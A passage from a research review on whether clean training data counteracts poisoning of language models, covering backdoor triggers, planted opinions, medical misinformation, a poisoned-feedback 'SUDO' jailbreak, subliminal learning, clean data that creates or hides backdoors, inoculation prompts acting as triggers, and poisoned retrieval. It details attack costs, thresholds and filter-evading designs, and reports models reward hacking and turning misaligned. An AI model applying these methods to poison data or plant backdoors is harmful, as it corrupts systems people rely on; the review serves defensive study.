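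The scarce-data row assumes that the ratio of features to examples stays fixed, as it might if developers enlarged a model along with its dataset. If a defender adds clean data without enlarging the model, that ratio falls and the model moves towards the ample-data case, so the defender may gain more than the table suggests.

Nobody has established which row describes a real language model. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the cap, because a model learns some patterns quickly and others very slowly, but they acknowledge that this link rests on untested assumptions. They say a model usually stops training where the clean loss curve still slopes, so part of the harm is proportional to ε. The exponent therefore starts near 1, then falls towards zero in smaller models and rises above 1 in larger ones. The theory also implies that harm can grow as training continues,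 even if the corrupted share of the data stays the same.

The theory assumes that the share of corrupted tokens matters, not their number, but the experiments behind the power law could not test this assumption. Halder and colleagues trained each size of model on a fixed number of tokens, from 8.7 billion for the smallest to 39.9 billion for the largest. If k of n tokens are corrupted, the share ε is k/n, so Cε^a equals (C/n^a)k^a. Because n was fixed for each size, the same results also fit a power law in the number of corrupted tokens, with the same exponent.

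The corrupted documents also contained a trigger (a symbol repeated ten times) followed by random characters or French text. A perfect learner could have confined the damage to prompts containing the trigger, so the harm on clean text was a side effect of learning the corrupted examples. Harm from text that directly contradicts clean data might follow a different curve.

### Opinions planted in web comments

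Graf and colleagues tested corrupted data that expresses an opinion. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one of two rival companies: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they repeated 40 of these texts in the pretraining data until the texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then gave each model 20 new questions, each with two answers that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded how often the model assigned a higher probability to the answer that matched the corrupted data.

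Clean models preferred that answer 52% to 55% of the time. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. The last column shows the increase that remained after instruction tuning, which was further training on clean examples of safe and helpful conversation.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 0.001% corrupted | 0.01% corrupted | 0.1% corrupted | 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
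|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 10.4 billion | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The effect levelled off at about 20 points, so diluting the bad data from 0.1% to 0.01% made almost no difference in the largest model. Diluting it tenfold again, to 0.001%, reduced the shift from 18.7 to 11.2 points, far less than a tenfold reduction. In the smallest model, which had not reached the plateau at 0.01%, the same step cut the shift to about a third.

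Within a row, the number of corrupted tokens and their share fall together. Comparisons between rows are more informative because Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text, about 40 tokens per parameter. The smallest model at a 0.01% share and the 709-million-parameter model at a 0.001% share were trained on about 260,000 and 284,000 corrupted tokens. They shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the first share was ten times the second. With ten times as many corrupted tokens, the same two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. At a constant share of 0.001%, the shift nearly quadrupled from the smallest model to the largest as the number of corrupted tokens rose twentyfold.

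The amount of corrupted text explains these figures better than its share does. This is surprising, because clean data could in principle contradict this kind of corruption. The clean data may have done little to counter it. The web contains a great deal about Boeing and Airbus, but perhaps few texts that directly answer which is better, and the clean models' nearly even preferences suggest that such texts did not strongly favour either side. Alternatively, the greater ability of larger models may have hidden a real benefit from the additional clean text, as it might have in the main backdoor comparison. One comparison does point towards a benefit, since about 520,000 corrupted tokens moved the largest model by 11.2 points, while about 600,000 moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0. Model size and dataset size changed together, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

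Instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. At a share of 0.1%, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model, compared with 4% in the 709-million-parameter model and 14% in the largest. At the two lower shares, 18% and 21% remained in the largest model. The remaining shifts in the two largest models were about 1 to 3 points, too small to compare precisely with so few questions. When the planted texts had no labels marking the question and the answer, no measurable shift remained at these sizes.

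To estimate what share an adversary could reach, Graf and colleagues followed simulated comments through a typical data pipeline. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments on those pages, and later filters kept 5.5% of what remained. Multiplying these gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of all pages. That is about twice the proportion of documents that come from Wikipedia in Dolma 3, the dataset they used. But it is a proportion of pages, and a planted text averaged fewer than 40 words, so the share of tokens would usually be much lower. It also assumes an adversary who tries to comment on every page.

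Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In one test, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Rewriting is therefore less likely to remove an opinion in ordinary prose than the gibberish used in many backdoors, even if clean data could in principle outweigh that opinion.

### A small share of the data can be a large share of a topic

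False medical information has caused harm at some of the smallest shares of training data in this literature. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with false medical articles written by GPT-3.5. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% were corrupted, and 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens.

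The researchers then tested much smaller shares. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding that replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took about 2,000 articles. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, notes that the corrupted models did as well as before on standard benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change. TechSpot reports that, at the same share, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information, though that figure means little without the rate for a clean model.

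Only 0.001% of the training tokens were false vaccine text, but most of the other 99.999% had nothing to do with vaccines. If The Pile contained, say, 10 million tokens of accurate text on vaccines, then 1 million false tokens would make up about 9% of the vaccine text. Adding more source code or fiction would leave that 9% unchanged. A defender worried about vaccine misinformation should therefore add accurate text on vaccines, which takes far less data than enlarging the whole collection but requires guessing the adversary's topic.

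Trustworthy surrounding text was not enough to prevent the harm. Most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed, a US government library of biomedical papers and abstracts that Alber and colleagues class as reliably moderated. TechSpot reports that the models also produced more harmful content on medical topics the adversary had not targeted.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the adversary must maintain the same share. This is reasonable if accurate text on vaccines grows in proportion to the dataset. But if success depends on the number of articles rather than their share, as it did for the backdoors in the previous section, 2,000 articles might be enough for the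 larger model too. Reducing the share within a dataset of fixed size cannot show which is right, because it also reduces the number of articles.

### Corrupted human preferences

Developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

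In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. The annotator aims to create a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request containing that word. The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

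The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without corruption, the smaller version preferred the safer answer in 73% of test pairs that contained the trigger. Corrupting 0.5% of the conversations (212) reduced this to 42.5%. But the annotator had to mislabel about 5% of the conversations, or roughly 2,100, to corrupt the finished language model. Mislabeling about 3% was enough to create a backdoor for a single topic, murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other harmful requests.

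The second stage is harder to attack because the adversary supplies only the prompts. The model writes the answers, and it has to produce harmful ones to triggered prompts before the reward model can reinforce them. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the training method tolerates mistaken labels because honest annotators often disagree. The attack is partly competing corruption because clean data, although it never contains the trigger, teaches the model to refuse the same harmful requests.

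The dataset stayed the same size throughout, so the threshold can be described equally well as 5% or as 2,100 conversations. When 3% of the data was corrupted, the attack failed after one pass through the prompts but worked after two, though less strongly than after one pass at 5%. Two passes at 3% include more corrupted prompts than one pass at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr infer that the share matters more than the absolute number seen in training. But the share was 3% both when the attack failed and when it worked, so the share alone cannot explain the outcome. The second pass also repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones, and it lengthened the training as a whole.

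### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, and the student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Because a person reading the data would see nothing to filter out, dilution is an attractive defence.

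Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested dilution on preferences for four animals. They started with 10,000 number sequences from a teacher biased toward one of the animals, then replaced varying fractions with random numbers or with sequences from an unbiased teacher. The student's preference for the animal generally weakened as the biased share fell. Because the total stayed at 10,000, the number of biased sequences fell along with their share, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

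Sequences from an unbiased teacher directly counteract the biased ones because they show how the same model continues numbers without the trait. The researchers also searched for the written instruction that best explained each dataset. This search generally identified the animal in mixtures where the student still changed, and it began to fail at about the dilution level where the student stopped changing. This suggests that dilution weakened the signal in the data as well as the student's response to it.

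Data can still be unsafe when a model trained on it shows no visible transfer. Two Llama models showed almost no effect when trained in the usual way on undiluted data from biased teachers. But they picked up the teachers' preferences when Hu, Koyejo and Potts added 16 meaningless tokens to each example's instructions, or trained only the part of the model that represents individual tokens. A level of dilution that is safe with one training method may therefore be unsafe with another. The researchers did not repeat the dilution test with these changes.

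### Which studies separate count from share?

| Study | What the corrupted data affected | What the researchers varied | Does it separate count from share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halder and colleagues | Prediction of clean text | Share, with a fixed number of tokens for each model size | No |
| Graf and colleagues | Preferences between companies | Share within each model; model and dataset size together | Partly |
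| Alber and colleagues | Medical answers | Share within a dataset of fixed size | No |
| Rando and Tramèr | Refusal of harmful requests after a trigger | Share in a fixed dataset; number of passes in one test | No |
| Hu, Koyejo and Potts | Favourite animal | Share among 10,000 examples | No |

None of these researchers added clean data while keeping the model and the corrupted examples the same, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors. For competing corruption, such a test would also need to vary the amount of clean text on the disputed question separately from the amount of clean text on everything else. If dilution works through competition, adding clean text on the disputed question should reduce the harm much more than adding other clean text.

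## Can clean data strengthen or hide a harmful behaviour?

In several recent experiments, models that learned little or nothing from a set of corrupted examples acquired a backdoor once the training data also included clean examples that closely resembled them. Such clean examples ought to have been the best material for dilution, because they teach a different response to nearly the same input. In other experiments, the corrupted examples taught a harmful behaviour by themselves, and clean data confined it to prompts that ordinary safety tests do not contain.

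### A backdoor that appears only in the mixture

Clarke and colleagues call it homeopathic learning when clean data creates a backdoor, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Their main experiment used subliminal learning, with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as the teacher. The researchers instructed it to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists, so the data contained no German words. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The researchers then trained a second copy of the model, the student, on the lists and gave it everyday requests, such as one for a short story.

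After training on 5,000 corrupted lists, the student never answered in German. After training on the same 5,000 lists and 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name Michael and to no others. Longer training does not explain this, because a student trained on only the corrupted lists for as many steps still never answered in German. More corrupted data did not produce the effect either, since the rate was at most 4% with 100,000 corrupted lists and no clean ones.

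In the runs with a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when the lists were all clean or all corrupted, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were corrupted. A separate set of runs gave 36.7% at that share and peaked when 35% were corrupted, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain. When the researchers removed the trigger names from every example, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They contrast their results with an earlier study of subliminal learning, in which taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the transfer.

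The effect does not require a hidden signal. In another experiment, the corrupted examples answered requests for a bird species with outdated names from an 1838 book by John James Audubon. Earlier work had found that training on such answers can make a model talk as if it lived in the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues put the user name Michael before each of these requests. The clean examples had other user names and gave bird names from the same book that are still current. With the 600 corrupted examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%.

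These percentages are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. When a researcher checked 220 of its positive verdicts on another student model, only 55.5% of the answers showed a coherent persona. Many of the rest contained scattered archaic fragments. But these fragments, like the persona, appeared only in answers to Michael, so the leniency casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence.

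A small image classifier behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues took a network that could already classify handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training set also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then tested the network on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, which those digits had never carried in training, and it classified 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set, this rate rose to 60.5%, but the network almost never made the mistake without the patch. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%. All these runs had the same number of training steps, so the network trained on each corrupted image about 38 times without the added images and about 8 times with them.

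On the digits 0 to 4, which the adversary had corrupted, training on the corrupted images alone taught the network the backdoor, but the network also classified 83.5% of unpatched digits as 7. Adding the clean images removed that error and left the response to the patch intact, so the backdoor was confined to patched images. The clean images also spread the backdoor to digits that the adversary had left alone.

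### Misalignment under an inoculation prompt

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful example starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the researchers who discovered the effect trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

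One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave it out when people use the model. They hope the model will learn to misbehave only on request. Anthropic uses the method in training its Claude models and reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in one such setting.

Clarke and colleagues tested how clean data interacts with this method. Their corrupted examples showed reward hacking, meaning they satisfied a scoring rule without properly doing the task, such as by filling a definition with keywords. Each came with an inoculation prompt that asked the model only to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks from before this training, under an ordinary assistant prompt.

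Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were corrupted, 6.7% of the student's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. With 194 corrupted and 776 clean examples, the rate was 15.7%. The count and the share of corrupted examples had both fallen by 80%, and the harm had more than doubled. Some of the answers were much worse than anything in the training data, such as advice to wait after a child may have swallowed a button battery. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5%. (The researchers report each run at its worst point in training, which raises all the trained models' rates a little.)

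### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. In the German experiment, every corrupted example contains both the task of continuing a list of numbers and the name Michael, so either could account for the unwanted trait. If a student model is trained only on corrupted examples, its data doesn't show which one matters. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which is evidence that the name matters.

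Let θ be the amount of the trait in the corrupted data, and let b_task and b_trig be the amounts that the student attributes to the task and to the trigger. With n_p corrupted and n_c clean examples, the student chooses the values that minimise

n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + q·n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_trig².

The *n_p* term measures how badly the student fits the corrupted examples. The *n_c* term penalises it for predicting the trait in clean examples. The value *q* measures how closely the clean tasks match the corrupted ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants *a* and *c* keep the student close to the original model. They act like *a* extra examples that contain only the task and *c* that contain only the trigger, none of which show the trait. The researchers assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because a model represents a whole type of task more strongly than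 one name.

At the minimum, c·b_trig equals (a + q·n_c)·b_task, and both equal n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig). The fraction of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger, L = b_trig/θ, is therefore

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

An ordinary conversation may contain the name but does not involve continuing lists of numbers, so L is also the fraction of the trait that appears in such a conversation. If both terms with c were zero, L would be 1 and the whole trait would appear. The term c/n_p is large when there are too few corrupted examples to link the trait to the trigger. The term c/(a + q·n_c) is the ratio of b_task to b_trig, so it is large when the student associates the trait mainly with the task. Clean data affects only this term, and only if q is above zero.

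Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 corrupted examples, c/n_p is 0.3, and the formula gives these values:

| Clean examples (n_c) | Match with the corrupted task (q) | c/(a + q·n_c) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 30 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 30 | 0.03 |

Without clean data, the task accounts for 30 times as much of the student's trait as the name does. Adding matching clean examples almost eliminates the task's share, while adding unrelated ones changes nothing. The row with q = 0.01 suggests that enough loosely related data could also have an effect.

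The formula also implies that reaching a given L requires a minimum number of corrupted examples. However much clean data there is, L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 corrupted examples, 0.25 for 500 and 0.06 for 100. If the total number of examples is fixed, L peaks at an intermediate corrupted share of no more than one half, as in the experiments.

Measurements of the internal states of two students are consistent with this account. Training on 100,000 corrupted lists alone moved the student's internal state slightly towards German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. Training on the mixture moved it about six times as far when the prompt mentioned Michael, and hardly at all in that direction when it mentioned other names.

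The formula fails in other cases. It predicts that corrupted examples alone will never transmit the trait, but 100,000 of them did so in Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, whose share of German answers peaked at 76% on average. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, the student was misaligned in 70% of its answers to Michael after training on 4,743 corrupted and 95,257 clean lists. The formula predicts a higher rate after training on 150,000 of each, but the rate was only 26%. The researchers call the formula a simplified hypothesis.

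### Which clean data has the effect?

Contrastive clean data consists of examples that match the corrupted ones in task and format but lack the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. It had the strongest effect in the experiments with language models. In the reward-hacking experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the corrupted examples at 20% of the data and varied the source of the clean ones.

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
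|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Mathematics word problems | 6.0% |
| None (all examples corrupted) | 6.7% |

General instructions had some effect here, perhaps because the tasks in the corrupted data, such as writing a poem or a function, were also fairly general. They had no effect in the German experiment, where replacing all the clean lists with Alpaca data reduced the rate to zero. In the bird experiment, students trained with general instructions almost never showed the persona. The most effective clean data there gave the modern names of the same birds that appeared in the corrupted examples.

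Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably cancel the effect while contrastive examples remained. When the researchers replaced half of the clean number lists with general instructions, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to those instructions. An adversary could also supply the contrastive examples along with the corrupted ones, since the contrastive examples contain nothing harmful for a filter to find.

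As the formula predicts, the effect needed a minimum number of corrupted examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 corrupted ones produced no German answers, 500 produced 18% and 1,500 produced 70%. Ordinary dilution still worked close to this minimum. With 500 corrupted lists, raising the number of clean ones from 25,000 to 200,000 cut the highest rates in two runs from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2%. The minimum seems to be about one corrupted example per training batch. But with 1,500 corrupted lists, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists, although only about half the batches then contained a corrupted example.

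These experiments show that clean data can create a backdoor, but not how often this happens in practice. The language models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Clarke and colleagues trained all the parameters of Gemma 3, the backdoor appeared in all nine runs but later vanished from six. They did not test pretraining, where clean data is far more varied and might contain few close matches for the corrupted examples. Souly and colleagues saw no such strengthening in their pretraining runs.

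### Clean data that hides a behaviour

Clean data plays a different role when the corrupted data is harmful by itself. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on recipes. The fish and seafood recipes, which made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the mix, all contained something poisonous, and the rest were safe. They then asked the models general questions, each in an ordinary version and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

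With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and matched the original model on a truthfulness test. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when a question about making quick money mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a bored user was on a fishing trip. The researchers call this conditional misalignment. In their main text, they report no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any of the three shares, but their detailed results show that GPT-4.1 gave some even at 10%.

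Insecure code produced a larger gap. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and tested the models with and without a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers without the coding prompt | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
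| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the ordinary questions, a small amount of clean data appeared to solve the problem. But with the coding prompt, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% barely changed GPT-4o's behaviour.

Clarke and colleagues tested the trigger's effect by training Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, with and without a distinctive system prompt on those corrupted examples. The clean data was general instructions. The ranges cover repeated runs, and the untrained model's rate was 4.8%.

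| Corrupted examples | Their system prompt | Clean examples | Misaligned answers with that prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Ordinary | 0 | – | 19.0–25.0% |
| 1,500 | Ordinary | 30,000 | – | 3.4–6.4% |
| 1,500 | "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 30,000 | 49.4–54.2% | 3.3–5.4% |
| 6,000 | A meaningless tag | 30,000 | 38.7–43.5% | at most 3.6% |

Dilution worked when the corrupted examples had an ordinary system prompt, although the researchers did not test separately for cues such as a mention of investments. When the examples had a distinctive prompt, the clean data removed the misalignment everywhere except under that prompt. Similarly, the backdoor in Pallakonda and colleagues' agent stayed tied to its trigger when clean examples were plentiful. General instructions could hide a behaviour here, although they did little to create one in most of the earlier experiments.

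Training on clean data after the corrupted data worked better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The rate of misaligned answers fell to about 0.1% on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. The rate was still higher with the coding prompt, but it was a small fraction of the rate that prompt produced in models trained on mixed data.

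### When the inoculation prompt becomes the trigger

Inoculation prompting deliberately ties a behaviour to an instruction, which can then act as a trigger. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on several kinds of harmful advice under the "malicious, evil" prompt. The model's answers were misaligned 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. That prompt openly requests bad behaviour, so when an adversary uses it, the model may simply be following the request.

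Innocent prompts that bring back the behaviour are more worrying. Dubiński and colleagues found that models inoculated against insecure code also gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking or honest, although untrained models did not. In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 examples that taught it to answer as Hitler, mixed with 3,000 harmless ones. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when questions used the same unusual format as the 90 examples. Training with an inoculation prompt about playing an unexpected character reduced this to nearly zero in nine of ten runs, but adding the prompt back after training raised it to nearly 100%. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. The results varied widely between runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only prompts that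 closely imitated it brought the persona back.

A variant that uses a learned word for a quarantined setting has the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), mentioning a quarantine raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51 on tests similar to the training data, and mentioning a sandbox or simulation also raised it.

Kwon and colleagues looked for a way to predict which prompts will act as triggers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of misaligned answers had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how similar the internal states produced by two prompts were, and 0.67 with how similar the prompts were in meaning. This could help a developer who knows the inoculation prompt search for other prompts that might act as triggers. The evidence is correlational and covers one family of models.

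### What a developer would miss

A developer might check a new batch of data by fine-tuning a small model on it and testing the result. The table shows what such checks would find in typical cases.

| Check | Clean data creates the behaviour | Clean data hides the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the corrupted batch alone | Little or no harm, even with the trigger | Harm on many prompts |
| Train on the full mixture, test with ordinary prompts | Little or no harm | Little or no harm |
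| Train on the full mixture, test with the right cue | Harm | Harm |

Auditing data in parts therefore catches poisonous recipes or insecure code, which do visible damage when a model trains on them alone. It misses the 5,000 number lists, which passed every such test and caused a problem only when combined with their clean counterparts. Clarke and colleagues conclude that auditors cannot always tell whether a subset is harmless without considering the rest of the data. They suggest that the problem could arise by accident when developers train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one specialised model has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger and the other models' outputs as the contrast.

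Testing the finished model catches both cases only if the tests include the right cue. A developer who knows that the data included fish recipes can ask about fishing trips, but one who doesn't know which examples were bad has little reason to try that. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that searching exhaustively for cues is practical.

Examining a model's internal features may reveal misalignment that ordinary prompts miss. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad data. Misaligned answers appeared when incorrect health advice made up 25% of the examples, or when insecure code made up 75%. An internal feature that they associate with a "toxic persona" was clearly more active at just 5%, where behavioural tests showed no misalignment. They did not try the cues that Dubiński and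 colleagues later used, so nobody knows whether the feature's activity reflected conditional misalignment. That explanation would be consistent with Dubiński and colleagues' finding that a model trained on only 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt.

### Remedies

Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from different sources. They have not tested this as a defence, but their runs without names give it some support. In those runs, nothing set the corrupted prompts apart and the backdoor never formed. Standardising templates would not help, though, if the subject itself sets the corrupted examples apart, as with fish.

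Another option is to put clean answers under the trigger. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, using six settings and models of up to 70 billion parameters. In training examples that carried an inoculation prompt, they replaced up to half of the unwanted responses with clean ones. The unwanted behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in line with the share of unwanted responses that remained, so replacing half of them about halved the behaviour, which still leaves a lot of it. This fits the earlier ratio k/(k + c), which counts only examples that contain the trigger. However, the number of unwanted responses fell along with their share, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

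Far fewer examples were enough when they came after the corrupted training. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected up to 200 answers that an inoculated model gave without any system prompt. They then trained the model to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt restored. On a dataset of dangerous sports advice, misalignment under that prompt fell to near zero in three models, from starting rates between 28.9% and 40.4%. The same amount of ordinary instruction data reduced it only partly. The consistency training also worked on paraphrases of the prompt, but for two other datasets some misalignment remained under the bluntest "malicious, evil" prompt.

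Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried placing the clean data outside the trigger. They paired a small set of clean examples with varied neutral prompts, repeated those examples often, and kept the inoculation prompt on all the other data. This reduced unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts to well below the level seen with standard inoculation, and also reduced emergent misalignment. The models still showed the behaviour when a prompt asked for it. This setup resembles the one that made the reward-hacking student worse under its inoculation prompt, so developers who use it should also test the model under that prompt.

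How developers produce the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give false answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the training answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind each answer cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, although part of that drop came from a change of format. Reasoning helped less in Qwen3-32B, and training it on its own answers did not help substantially.

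Most of these remedies require developers to know something about the problem beforehand. Anthropic acknowledges that inoculation requires them to know which behaviour they want to prevent, and training on clean answers under a trigger requires them to know the trigger. A developer who has written the inoculation prompt knows the behaviour and the trigger, but one whose data an adversary has corrupted may not know either.

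## Does retrieving more genuine passages protect a system that reads documents?

A developer can add trusted documents to the collection that a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches, or put more of them in the prompt by retrieving, say, fifty passages instead of five. Enlarging the collection, for example from one million documents to ten million, gives almost no protection against planted passages. Retrieving more passages gives some protection, but how much depends heavily on whether the added passages answer the user's question.

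### Why a larger collection hardly helps

The retriever, the search component of a RAG system, typically converts the question and each text in the collection into a list of numbers. It scores each text by how similar its list is to the question's, then passes the k highest-scoring texts to the language model. Many experiments set k to five.

Suppose an adversary plants N texts about one question, and all of them score higher than the genuine texts. The corrupted share of what the model reads is then

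min(N, k)/k,

where min(N, k) is the smaller of the two numbers. The size of the collection does not appear in this formula. With k at five, five planted texts fill every place, whether the collection holds a thousand texts or a billion. A new genuine text lowers the share only if it scores higher than a planted one, and most texts in a large collection are about something else.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *PoisonedRAG*. They took 100 questions from each of three public question sets. For each question, they chose a false answer and planted five texts that supported it. Five texts are about 0.0002% of a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia texts, but they made up 96% of what the model read. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. The attack still succeeded on 95% of the same questions when the collection held 21 million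 Wikipedia texts, about eight times as many. Across all three question sets and two versions of the attack, the success rate in the larger collection ranged from 91% to 100%.

The planted texts changed at most 0.4% of the answers to 1,000 other questions, so tests on ordinary questions would probably miss them, as they would a backdoor.

### Reading more passages

Zou and colleagues also tested a defence they call knowledge expansion, in which the model reads more passages than the adversary is likely to have planted. They kept five planted texts per question and raised the number of passages read to 50, so about 10% were corrupted. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from several articles, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 41%. In a version of the attack that assumed the adversary knew the retriever's parameters, it fell from 94% to 43%.

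This test kept the number of corrupted passages fixed while their share fell, so the number alone cannot explain the result. Dilution worked, but weakly, since cutting the corrupted share to a tenth cut the attack's success rate to a little under half.

In another experiment, the model always read five passages and Zou and colleagues varied how many of them were corrupted. The table gives the success rate for the version of the attack in which the attacker had no access to the retriever.

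| Corrupted passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single false passage among four genuine ones misled the system about half the time. Adding a second false passage that repeated the same answer raised that rate by 10 to 28 percentage points. Because each added false passage replaced a genuine one, the increase may come from the repetition or from having one fewer genuine passage.

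The two experiments together suggest that the share of corrupted passages a model reads matters more than their number. On HotpotQA, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with one corrupted passage in five, and 41% of the time with five in fifty. Chance could account for some of that gap, since the test used only 100 questions, and a retriever's lower-ranked passages are also less relevant.

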